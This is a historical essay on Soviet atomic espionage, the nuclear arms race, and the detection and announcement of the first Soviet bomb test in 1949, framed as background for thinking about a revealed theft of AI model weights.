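# The revelation of Soviet atomic espionage and the nuclear arms race, and what it suggests about a revealed theft of AI weights

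## The American atomic monopoly and its secrets, 1945 to 1949

On September 23, 1949, President Harry Truman announced that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union. In early February 1950, Americans learned that British police had arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American wartime bomb project who had passed Moscow secrets that helped it build its own bomb. That same winter, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go forward. People concerned with the security of advanced AI now ask whether something similar would follow if the public learned that a state had stolen the weights of a leading model, the numbers it learned in training.

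The Soviet bomb, the spying that helped its builders, and the public disclosure of each could all have changed American policy, and they are easy to confuse. They all affected a country that had been the only one with the bomb for four years and had formed firm ideas about what the bomb's secret was.

### Fission, fuel and implosion

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, most of these neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain size, the critical mass, each fission causes more than one other on average, and the reaction multiplies explosively in about a millionth of a second. The designer has to keep the fuel below that threshold until firing,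 then push it well past before the heat blows it apart.

Two bomb fuels were practical in the 1940s, and each needed its own industry. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the uranium-238 around it, so a plant has to separate the two by their tiny difference in weight. The Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb program that General Leslie Groves ran for the Army, did this at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, partly by pumping uranium gas through millions of very fine barriers. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Engineers at Hanford, Washington, made it in nuclear reactors (then called "piles"), where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, and then extracted it chemically from the spent fuel.

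A uranium-235 bomb could use a simple gun design, which fires one piece of fuel into another. The Army dropped such a bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. The gun would not work with reactor-made plutonium, which contains an isotope, plutonium-240, that splits spontaneously and gives off stray neutrons. These would have started the chain reaction while the two pieces were still closing, and the bomb would have fizzled. When the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, established this in 1944, its staff turned to implosion, in which high explosive surrounds a ball of plutonium and squeezes it from all sides until it is dense enough to become critical. Because a blast spreads outward from wherever it starts, it would squash the ball unevenly. To prevent this, the laboratory had to cast "lenses", blocks of faster and slower explosive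 that reshaped many separate blasts into a single sphere moving inward, and build switches that fired all the detonators almost simultaneously. Nobody was sure implosion would work until the test in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945.

Groves nevertheless regarded the design as the smaller achievement. He told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy in November 1945 that the "real secret" lay in preparing the material, not in the work at Los Alamos. He said that if he had to duplicate the project from another country, the separation plants would worry him most. The project had cost a little over $2 billion and employed 120,000 people directly at its peak. Success at small scale had given little guidance. Groves compared having the pilot plant for Hanford to having the headline of a three-column newspaper story without the story.

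The historian of science Michael Gordin observes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that physicists tended to locate the secret in the physics, while engineers like Groves located it in the industry and logistics. The disagreement matters for judging any theft. A spy can carry a description of an implosion bomb in an envelope, but the recipient still needs a plant like Hanford to make the plutonium, so the description's value depends on how soon the recipient has fuel for the bomb.

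### What the government published and what it kept

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the first secret, that an atomic bomb could be built. Six days later, on August 12, 1945, the government released a technical history of the project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, chairman of the Princeton physics department, which became known as the Smyth Report.

Truman personally approved the release of the Smyth Report. Wellerstein (2017) explains in *The Smyth Report* that the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant wanted citizens to have the basic facts they would need for decisions about atomic energy. Groves wanted a clear line between what was public and what was secret, because some 500,000 people had worked on the project and he feared that many small leaks would otherwise end secrecy. Anyone could discuss what was in the report, but had to assume that everything else remained secret on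 pain of prosecution. The rules allowed Smyth to include only what was already known, fairly obvious, or of no real bearing on making bombs. As a result, the report covered physics much more fully than chemistry or engineering. Oppenheimer disliked the draft chapters on Los Alamos because the security cuts had removed so much of the laboratory's work.

Implosion remained secret. According to a letter in the Princeton Alumni Weekly, a group of University of Pennsylvania physicists, none of them from the bomb project, worked out the physics behind the report and submitted a book on it in 1946. Security concerns delayed the book until 1948, and officials persuaded the group to drop its discussion of implosion.

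People disagreed from the start about whether the Smyth report had given away too much. British officials had been reluctant to see it published, and critics thought it would help the Soviets. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Senate committee, told Groves that the fundamental science was now in print around the world. Groves answered that the report contained only science that people already knew or could easily deduce. He said that if this was what McMahon meant by fundamental, it had been known since 1939.

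### The first spy case and the Atomic Energy Act

In December 1945 McMahon introduced a bill to put atomic energy under civilian control. Its section titled "Dissemination of Information" leaned toward openness in basic science. The first public revelation of atomic espionage came after the bill was introduced.

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected on September 5, 1945, with more than a hundred documents that exposed a Soviet spy network in Canada. The Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, told Truman and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, within weeks. All three kept the spying secret, and in November they signed a joint declaration in favor of international control of atomic energy. The story became public in February 1946, when the columnist Drew Pearson broke it on American radio and Canadian police began detaining suspects. On March 4 British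 police arrested Allan Nunn May, a physicist from the wartime Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal, who had given reports and small samples of uranium to Soviet intelligence. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

The espionage had not affected the debate over the bill during the five months it was kept secret, but within weeks of the disclosure senators were rewriting the bill. They renamed its "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information". Congress created a legal category, "restricted data", that covered all information on the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of their fuel and the use of that fuel for power, unless the new civilian agency decided it was safe to publish. An idea in this category was secret from the moment someone had it, even if no official had classified it. A person who passed such data to another country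 with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if a jury recommended it. The law also cut off the exchange of information with Britain and Canada, which had both contributed people and technology to the wartime project.

The demand for secrecy predated the spy case. In October 1945, before the public had heard of any spies, the War Department had backed a rival bill with heavy penalties. The revelation seems to have strengthened the position of people who were already arguing for secrecy.

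The spy case's effect on international control is harder to establish. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage dangerous atomic activities and inspect for violations, with no veto over punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Soviet diplomats wanted the bombs destroyed first and resisted both the inspection and the loss of the veto, and by the end of the year the talks at the United Nations were deadlocked. The spy case made Americans warier of sharing anything with Moscow, but the two sides would have disagreed about inspection and the order of steps without it.

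Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on August 1. In the act's opening findings, Congress called the bomb's military significance "evident" but said that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society. Three of the bodies the act created were central to the decisions of 1949 and 1950.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) consisted of five civilians whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. From January 1947 it owned the plants, the fissionable material and the laboratories, and decided what research to pursue. It could make bombs only with the President's express direction, which he had to renew at least once a year. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), describes the establishment it inherited in 1947 as "little more than the remnants" of the wartime organization.

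Oppenheimer chaired the nine-member General Advisory Committee (GAC), which advised the AEC on scientific and technical questions. Its standing came from its members' reputations, and the commissioners were free to reject its advice.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each house of Congress. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and in July 1947 the AEC told Congress that it discussed with the committee the matters it could not put in a public report. The committee could hold closed hearings, draft legislation and press the President, but it could not order the AEC to build anything. All three could argue over a question as large as a new class of weapon, but the decision was Truman's.

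### Forecasting the Soviet bomb

Much postwar planning depended on how long the monopoly would last. In September 1945, Gordin reports, Groves told a War Department meeting that the Soviets would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace, or about eight with a major effort. In October he told the House that a great power would need five to twenty years, depending on how hard it tried. In November he told the Senate that it would take fifteen to twenty years if the country worked in complete secrecy, and five to seven if it had extensive help from American, British and Swiss industry. When McMahon asked whether this was a pure guess, Groves said it was his guess, based on what the Americans had needed to do the job.

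Houghton (2014) recounts in *(W)Archives* that on June 1, 1945, Groves attended a meeting where the heads of the project's main contractors gave their views of Soviet industry. James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant without American know-how. Walter Carpenter of DuPont, which built Hanford, thought a similar plant would take them "at least four or five years", assuming they already had the basic plans. Carpenter's estimate proved the better one, as the Soviets tested a plutonium bomb four years and three months later, but Groves left the meeting more confident in the longer estimates. In June 1948 he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent them the project's complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered.

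Scientists outside the government's inner circle generally gave shorter estimates. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that a Soviet bomb might take six years. In 1946, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz argued for five years, or 1951. Oppenheimer, who knew far more secrets, wrote in April 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". Gordin observes that people with more access to classified information tended to give longer estimates, and that the shorter ones were closer, though still too long. He also notes that forecasters seldom specified what they were forecasting (the basic science, a working reactor, a first test, a stockpile), so they could keep predicting "five years" from 1945 to 1949.

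The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its predecessor made the official forecasts. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the series, and the surviving documents support its account.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 15, 1947 | 1951 | None given; "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 6, 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
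| July 1, 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The wording shows that the analysts put little weight on the early date. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the July memorandum to Truman, gives mid-1950 only as the first date at which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible". In a State Department cover note for the 1949 estimate, R. Gordon Arneson confirmed mid-1950 as the earliest feasible date, or mid-1951 if the Soviets were relying only on heavy-water reactors. The mid-1953 date is on record because McMahon, by then chairman of the Joint Committee, read it from the estimate at a hearing that October (Burr 2009). Arneson explained that the estimate assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly because military planners wanted to be safe. Even so, the first Soviet test, on August 29, 1949, came about ten months before the earliest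 date and nearly four years before the most probable one.

The main error concerned uranium. Groves had secured 97 percent of the world's known supply through a purchasing trust with the British, and CIA analysts estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys. They had better evidence from an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. He reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. The United States produced only three to five tons of it a year. Steury notes that the shipments implied as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but that the analysts relied on the surveys instead. They also judged Soviet progress by American experience, which was a poor guide to timing because the Soviets already knew the bomb would work and Stalin could devote the economy to it regardless of the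 harm to civilians.

Estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb hardly took espionage into account, even though newspaper readers had known since February 1946 that Soviet agents had been inside the Allied atomic project, and Congress had rewritten a law because of it. Gordin finds no estimate from these years that explicitly allowed for stolen information, and Groves, who knew the most about the spying, seems not to have considered it at all. If the plants were the real secret, as he believed, stolen designs would save the Soviets little time. The CIA's analysts held a similar view, and Steury found that they still held it in July 1950, five months after Fuchs was arrested.

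## What the spies gave the Soviet Union and how much time it saved

Whether Groves and the CIA's analysts were right to discount stolen designs depends on what the spies handed over and what Soviet engineers still had to build. The first important document to reach Moscow was the MAUD report, which arrived in October 1941, before the Manhattan Project existed. In it, a committee of British physicists concluded that about twenty-five pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviet Union, had passed the report to its embassy in London.

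For almost a year Soviet leaders did nothing with the spies' intelligence. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, gives two reasons: the German army was closing in on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a modest research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of it. As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only 400 more people for the main laboratory. Stalin turned the project into a crash program on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. He had received secret reports for years that the Allies were working on a bomb, but only the open use of one led him to match their effort.

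### The four main sources

Klaus Fuchs, a German Communist who had fled to Britain, gave the Soviet Union the most information. He began in 1941 and later went to New York with the British mission to work on gaseous diffusion, the barrier method of enriching uranium. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where he stayed until June 1946 and had access to everything the laboratory knew about weapons. His courier in America was Harry Gold, an industrial chemist. In September 1945 Fuchs told Gold how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, and the following month Beria received a detailed plan of the implosion bomb. Fuchs went on to head theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research laboratory, and kept reporting until 1948 or early 1949. His reports included early American ideas for a hydrogen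 bomb.

Theodore Hall was the youngest physicist at Los Alamos. He had graduated from Harvard at 18, and in 1944, at 19, he offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York. According to Soviet intelligence records from the time, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Hall thought the Soviet Union should know about the bomb so that no one could blackmail it at a peace conference. His friend Saville Sax carried his reports, as did Lona Cohen later, an American working for Soviet intelligence. Hall described implosion, and a Soviet cable of May 26, 1945, shows that he also reported on ways of separating uranium isotopes. The American public did not learn about him for decades.

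David Greenglass was an Army sergeant and machinist without scientific training. At Los Alamos he worked on molds for the explosive lenses, and in 1945 he gave Gold sketches and written descriptions of them, along with the names of people he thought might spy. He later testified that he had also passed on a diagram of the whole bomb. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for Congress, ranks him as the least useful of the spies it covers. When a Soviet official asked him for a formula for the lenses, he could not supply it. After Gold collected papers from Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip, his Soviet superior sent him back to Fuchs but thought a second visit to Greenglass was not worth the trouble. Greenglass was probably most useful for confirming parts of what Fuchs had reported.

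Allan Nunn May, whose arrest in 1946 alerted the public to atomic spying, knew more about reactors than about weapons. From Montreal he made three visits to the Chicago laboratory where physicists had worked on many of the problems of the Hanford reactors. The samples he gave a Soviet military officer in 1945 included 162 micrograms of uranium-235. May claimed that most of what he had reported was about to be published anyway. The Joint Committee's staff did not believe him, because he had known far more than the government had released even by 1951. But his knowledge does not establish how much he passed on.

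### What the papers contained

The spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material in all, according to a count by the historians John Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev that *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites. In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, Gordin gave a narrower figure of about 1,000 pages of "very pertinent" information.

Much of the material concerned producing fuel. Fuchs reported on gaseous diffusion in detail and on electromagnetic separation, and another source, Russell McNutt, supplied plant designs from Oak Ridge. This information could spare Soviet engineers some expensive mistakes. The Americans had built three kinds of separation plant because they did not know which would work best, and gaseous diffusion, which Fuchs had worked on, had proved far superior.

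The bomb design took up less paper and was easier to pass on. Its most valuable part was a warning that a gun design would not work with plutonium. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) ranks this warning above everything else that Fuchs and Hall supplied. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to experiment on. They knew from theory that it should sustain a chain reaction, but Holloway says that its spontaneous splitting was entirely new to them. Without the warning, they could have spent years designing a plutonium gun.

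Historians disagree about how much detail the spies sent with the warning. Gordin said in his talk that Fuchs and Hall conveyed only the basic idea of implosion, without scales or formulas, and left the Soviets to work out the rest. Holloway thinks Fuchs gave a "rather detailed description" of the bomb, and the Joint Committee's staff wrote that he had sent extensive quantitative data on the weapons work. The fuller account fits better with the Soviets' decision to copy the bomb, because the basic idea alone would have given them little to copy.

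### Copying and checking

The first Soviet bomb, RDS-1 (the Americans called its test Joe-1), followed the American implosion design closely. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy because they were under pressure to finish quickly. They also had reason to fear failure, which made a proven design safer for them than a better but untested one. Soviet scientists later said that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed, and that after it succeeded he crossed out "execution" and wrote in the title Hero of Socialist Labor. Nobody has found the list, and Holloway does not think it existed, but he thinks the story fairly reflects what the scientists believed was at stake.

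The Soviets could safely copy the American design only if the documents were genuine. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that a second source helped because Fuchs and Hall both described the same design, which made it less likely that American counterintelligence had planted it. Beria still ordered repeated checks. According to Gordin, he set up several parallel laboratories to carry them out and kept a group of German scientists working separately on a bomb in case the Soviet team failed.

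Very few people knew where the information came from. Only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could read the spies' material, and they had to sign a pledge not to share it. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues that he had it, so he passed on its contents by suggesting "promising lines of research" in meetings and seminars (Holloway's history of the project, quoted in Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). The scientists then did the research themselves. They came to admire his intuition, and some supposed that another Soviet group had already worked on the same problem.

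This way of working used up some of the time the theft had saved. Chernyshev (2025), a member of the laboratory that designed RDS-1, reports in a history of the project that its staff set off more than 100 tons of explosives while developing the bomb. They had to work out for themselves how detonation waves converge and how metals behave under extreme pressure. But repeating the work also gave the Soviet Union people who understood the bomb and could improve it, which drawings alone would not have done.

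Thousands of other engineers and workers learned the basics from a public source, the Smyth Report, which the Soviet government printed in 30,000 copies in 1946. Gordin calls it a checklist of the problems to be solved in separating isotopes and a primer for people new to nuclear engineering. He thinks historians overrate espionage mainly because they underrate what was already public, such as the number and kinds of plants a bomb project needed. This supports the critics who had feared that the report would help the Soviets, since a country starting from scratch gained a good deal even from an outline.

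### Ore, reactors and plants

Stolen documents could not supply uranium, which the Soviet Union had hardly prospected for before the war. Chernyshev puts Soviet output at 2 tons in 1944 and 7 tons in 1945. The first Soviet production reactor needed 150 tons. The Soviets did not have to enrich this uranium first, because a plutonium reactor can run on natural uranium, as the physicist Frank von Hippel points out in American Scientist (2010).

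Germany supplied uranium that the Soviets lacked. In May 1945, Khariton and a colleague found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town and shipped it home. According to Khariton, Kurchatov said the find had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Chernyshev puts the saving at several years. The Soviets then opened large mines in their zone of Germany, and by 1949 about 73 percent of the uranium they had accumulated came from Germany and Czechoslovakia. Groves's purchasing trust had bought up most of the known deposits, but the Soviets found new ones when they looked.

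After that, the project depended on how fast the plants could produce plutonium. Chernyshev gives the main dates:

- On December 25, 1946, Kurchatov started the experimental reactor, which held nearly 48 tons of uranium metal and oxide and 420 tons of very pure graphite.
- In June 1948 the first production reactor, in the Urals, reached full power.
- In December 1948 a chemical plant beside it began extracting plutonium from the spent fuel.
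- In February 1949 the first plutonium went to a metalworking plant.
- In August 1949 workers finished the plutonium hemispheres for RDS-1, and on August 29 the Soviets tested it.

The plutonium core was ready in the same month as the test, which is good evidence that the wait for fuel determined when the test took place. A shortage of uranium ore held up the first reactor until the end of 1946, and building and running the plants took most of the time after that. The Americans thought the Soviets had been remarkably quick, but the test came two years later than Kurchatov had originally promised, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss the 1947 date. Chernyshev doubts that an earlier decision by Stalin would have helped much, since there was no uranium to work with. His history celebrates the project and plays down foreign help after 1945, but Holloway, who has no such motive, also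 singles out uranium as the great difference between the Soviet and American projects.

The Soviet enrichment program supports the same conclusion. Fuchs had worked on gaseous diffusion for much of 1944 and had passed on a great deal about it. Yet the Soviet plant did not produce its first enriched uranium until November 1949, after the first Soviet bomb test, and the Soviets did not test a bomb that used the material until 1951. Soviet engineers knew which process to use and roughly how it worked, but they still had to make it run on an industrial scale.

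The project also needed people. At the end of 1945 the main Soviet institutes had about 140 physicists working on nuclear questions and just over 100 radiochemists. Universities set up special faculties to train more. The plutonium complex in the Urals took 45,000 people to build, and official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 working on the project in some way, about 200,000 of them in the mines of Eastern Europe. But the leading Soviet physicists were strong. Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had worked out by 1941, without help from spies, that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. Physicists like them could judge what the spies sent and put it to use.

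### How much time the theft saved

Soviet designers worked on the bomb while the plants produced its fuel, and the test could take place only when both the design and the fuel were ready. The stolen design therefore brought the test forward only if the Soviets' own design would have been finished after the fuel. If Soviet designers could have perfected implosion without help by the August 1949 test, the stolen design saved no time.

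They probably could not have, but the delay would have been limited. Los Alamos took about a year to go from discovering the problem with plutonium to testing an implosion bomb. Without the warning, the Soviets might have discovered the problem only when their own reactors gave them plutonium to measure, between 1947 and early 1949. If they had then needed a year or two, the test would have slipped to 1950 or 1951 at the latest. And if they had never got implosion to work, they could have made a simple gun-type bomb once they had enough enriched uranium, which they had by about 1951. So the implosion design probably saved them no more than about two years. The theft as a whole could have saved more, because the spies' data on diffusion may also have sped up work on the enrichment plants.

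In the best-known official estimate, the Joint Committee's staff concluded in April 1951 that Fuchs, Greenglass, May and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist from the Canadian project, had advanced the Soviet program by 18 months "as a minimum". They reasoned that the American program would have been at least 18 months further along by 1951 if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945. This assumes that the two countries faced the same obstacles, but the Americans had plenty of uranium and the Soviets did not. The list of spies was also wrong. The staff left out Hall and ranked Pontecorvo second to Fuchs, though they admitted that he might not have passed on anything before he fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950, a year after the first Soviet test.

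The same study quotes rougher guesses from William Laurence, the science writer of the *New York Times*. Fuchs's former colleagues at Los Alamos thought he had brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least a year. Laurence himself was convinced it was at least 3 years and possibly as many as 10, but gave no calculation. Ten years is hard to believe, because the Soviets had working reactors and enrichment plants of their own by 1950.

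Holloway, who interviewed many of the Soviet scientists, judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. He later told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that it would still have built one, only more slowly, because it had the physicists. His estimate is the most useful of these because it is based on what the Soviets had.

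Gordin gives no figure for the time saved, but he told the Carnegie Council that the Soviets would probably have built a bomb "in not much longer" without the spies. His account suggests that the theft may have reduced their uncertainty more than it saved them time. They knew that a plutonium gun would fail and that implosion had worked, so they could commit their scarce plutonium to a single design with some confidence. They may still have had to wait until 1949 for the reactors to produce enough of it.

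The first American test took place on July 16, 1945, and the first Soviet one four years and six weeks later. If the spies saved the Soviet Union 18 months, as the Joint Committee estimated, then without them the Soviet test would have taken place at the end of February 1951, more than five and a half years after the American one. By that estimate, the spies cut the interval by a little over a quarter. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates.

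| Source of estimate | Time saved | First Soviet test without spies | Time after first American test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual test | – | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Fuchs's former colleagues | At least 1 year | August 1950 or later | At least 5 years 1 month |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | At least 18 months | February 1951 or later | At least 5 years 7 months |
| Holloway | About 16 to 40 months | 1951 or 1952 | About 5½ to 7½ years |
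| Laurence | 3 to 10 years | August 1952 to August 1959 | About 7 to 14 years |
| Gordin | No figure | "Not much longer" | – |

These figures are all estimates, because the only Soviet project had the stolen material from the beginning and there is no project without it for comparison. The estimated delay is shorter if one removes only the implosion papers than if one removes everything since 1941, including the early reports that helped persuade Stalin to start. Gordin, in his reply to Schweber and colleagues, says he avoids such what-if reasoning altogether.

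The people who knew most also had reputations to defend. When the extent of the spying came out in Russia around 1990, former intelligence officers claimed much of the credit for the bomb. Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version*, rejected the claim on behalf of the physicists. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, sees national pride at stake too, because the dispute raised the question of whether Russia could do original work or had to keep borrowing from the West.

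Western forecasts provide a rough check on these estimates. Gordin reports that Bethe and Seitz gave 1951 as the date of a Soviet bomb. They took no account of spying, so this was in effect a forecast of a bomb built without it, and it agrees well with Holloway and the Joint Committee. The agreement may be partly luck, because Bethe and Seitz knew little about Soviet uranium or plants. Still, if a Soviet bomb without espionage would have come in 1951 or 1952, it would have come before mid-1953, the date the CIA considered most probable. The spies made the American surprise of 1949 greater, but the CIA would probably have been surprised without them.

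## Detecting and announcing the first Soviet test, August to October 1949

The Soviet government kept its test of August 29 secret. Burr explains that its leaders did not want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work, and did not know that the Americans could detect a test from a distance. The American detection system had been running routinely only since that spring.

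### Filters, flights and laboratories

In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's Chief of Staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had raised the matter within a week of his appointment that April, according to *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996). A new Air Force office took over the work and tried several methods at American nuclear tests in the Pacific in 1948. Air sampling worked well. An aircraft carried filter paper in the airstream, and technicians on the ground measured the radioactivity of the dust it caught.

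The office asked for $30 million for research in its first year, but reviewers cut this to $6 million, according to an inside account by Northrup and Rock published in the CIA's classified journal in 1966. A Defense Department committee under Oppenheimer would pay only for work on radioactive debris and on distinguishing explosions from earthquakes. It thought listening for distant sound waves showed too little promise.

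Weather planes carried the filters on regular flights over the North Pacific. The crews did not know what the filters were for, only that they had to depressurize the plane every three hours and insert a new sheet. A filter set off an alert if it gave more than 50 radioactive counts a minute. The office had lowered this threshold from 100 on August 1, four weeks before the Soviet test.

On Saturday, September 3, a plane flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson in Alaska. One of its filters, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet east of the Kamchatka Peninsula, read 85. This was the system's 112th alert, and none of the earlier ones had come from a nuclear explosion. A second filter from the same plane read 153. Under the old threshold, the staff would have ignored the first filter but not the second. They spent Labor Day weekend in Washington plotting how fast the radioactivity decayed. A chart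 from Friday's intelligence briefing showed 1953 as the most likely year for the first Soviet test.

The Air Force sent up more planes to find the rest of the cloud. Before they had finished, a routine flight brought back a filter with twenty times the radioactivity count of the first. Between September 3 and 16, crews flew 92 special missions over an area stretching from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles, and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Tracerlab, a private company, did most of the chemical analysis for the Air Force. By early September 7, tests had shown that the first samples contained fission products.

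These could still have come from a reactor accident. On September 9, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter gave Truman a *Report of Surveillance* (1949) that listed four possible causes: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, an explosion or waste at a Soviet atomic plant, or gases from the American plutonium works at Hanford blown out to sea and back.

That evening the radioactive air was heading out over the Atlantic, and the Air Force wanted the British to sample it. According to Hewlett and Duncan, this put Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, in a difficult position, because the Atomic Energy Act had cut off the exchange of atomic information with Britain and even a warning about the cloud might violate the Act. Wilson telephoned the British representative in Washington anyway, and British aircraft soon collected more of the debris. Without the call they could have missed it, because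 their next routine sampling flight was not due until September 14.

Chemists can date an explosion because fission creates many radioactive isotopes in known proportions, and each decays at its own rate. Barium-140, for example, loses half its atoms in about 13 days and zirconium-95 in about 64, so the ratio of barium to zirconium halves roughly every 16 days. A chemist can calculate the day of the fission from the ratio in a sample. A bomb makes all the isotopes at once, so every pair should give the same age. A reactor makes them over weeks or months, during which the long-lived ones build up while the short-lived ones decay, so different pairs give different ages. The ages in the September samples agreed well, and the samples came from such a wide area that a single large explosion was the only likely source. The Air Force's analysts placed it between August 27 and 30.

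The debris also contained evidence of the bomb's materials. Plutonium, for instance, yields about ten times as much ruthenium-106 as uranium-235 does when it splits. Tracerlab also found neptunium-239, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons. To interpret the neptunium, the company needed a comparison sample, which Los Alamos irradiated over the weekend of September 10 and delivered on Monday. The analysts concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb with a layer of natural uranium around the core. The American implosion bomb used the same materials, but that did not prove theft, because a team with reactors and no enriched uranium might have chosen them independently.

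Two other laboratories checked the result. Radiochemists at Los Alamos analyzed a separate sample and found fission products no more than about a month old. The Navy had been collecting rainwater in Washington and at Kodiak, Alaska, since April, and its scientists later extracted plutonium from the Kodiak water. The mix of plutonium isotopes indicated an explosion rather than a reactor accident.

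Seismographs did not detect Joe-1, although the press guessed that they had. *Russians Have Bomb*, a United Press report in New Zealand's *Greymouth Evening Star* of September 24, called the method a closely guarded secret but pointed to new American instruments like those used to record earthquakes. Northrup and Rock report that the staff searched the seismic and acoustic records in September and found nothing. Only a later search of the acoustic records turned up weak signals at two stations. These fixed the site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and the force of the explosion at about 20,000 tons of TNT.

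The detection system nearly lost its funding during this work. By September 16, a Defense Department review begun in the spring had ended with an order to stop further spending on detection, and the office had to persuade the research board's chairman to reverse it.

William Webster, who handled atomic energy for Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, feared that officials would disagree about what such indirect evidence meant. He therefore proposed a panel of eminent scientists under Vannevar Bush, whom both the military and the AEC trusted. Its other members were Oppenheimer, the physicist Robert Bacher, who had been an AEC commissioner, and Admiral William Parsons. The panel questioned the scientists on September 19 and agreed that the evidence was "consistent with" the explosion of an atomic bomb.

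### Whether to tell the public

About three hundred people now knew of the finding. The AEC's commissioners had been impatient for an announcement since September 14, partly because so many people knew and partly because the law required them to keep the Joint Committee informed. Johnson had been the main obstacle. Webster told him that 95 percent of the experts accepted that there had been a test, but Johnson sided with the other 5 percent.

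Once the panel had reported, the AEC sent a general by military plane to fetch its chairman, David Lilienthal, from his holiday on Martha's Vineyard. Lilienthal saw Truman on the afternoon of September 20 and asked him to make a frank announcement. Bacher expected the news to leak and wanted the government to speak first. Oppenheimer hoped an announcement would help free atomic energy from needless secrecy. The military also favored an announcement. It "wanted instant release", according to notes that George Elsey, a White House aide, took of Truman's own account. The notes survive with a draft of the *Statement by the President* (1949).

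Truman wanted to wait. Britain had devalued the pound on September 18, strikes threatened at home, and the United Nations General Assembly was meeting in New York. In Elsey's notes, Truman explains that he wanted to be sure the Soviets had a bomb, and that the bomb and the devaluation together would have been "2 shocks too much". He had also stopped the AEC from telling the Joint Committee, on the ground that this was a matter of military defense.

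Savage (1949), in *Memorandum by the Executive Secretary of the Policy Planning Staff*, records that Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the British foreign minister, Ernest Bevin, were advising against an announcement on September 21. Truman's press secretary, Charles Ross, agreed because he thought that a presidential statement would dramatize the event and that Americans already had about as much bad news as they could stand. The State Department had nonetheless been drafting questions and answers since the evening of September 19, in case Truman suddenly changed his mind.

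He did so within two days. On September 22 Truman showed Senator McMahon the panel's report and told him that he would announce the test the next day. By nine the next morning, the State Department knew that the statement would come at eleven. Northrup and Rock write that officials were still discussing a delay of a few days on September 23 when they learned by telephone that a rumor of the test had reached the news wires and would be on the street within an hour. Since the announcement was already planned, the rumor, if there was one, probably did no more than rule out a last-minute postponement.

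Burr (2019), in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, writes that the White House had another motive, to announce the test before Moscow could do so triumphantly. This motive is plausible, but neither Elsey nor Savage recorded it, and the fear of a leak is better documented.

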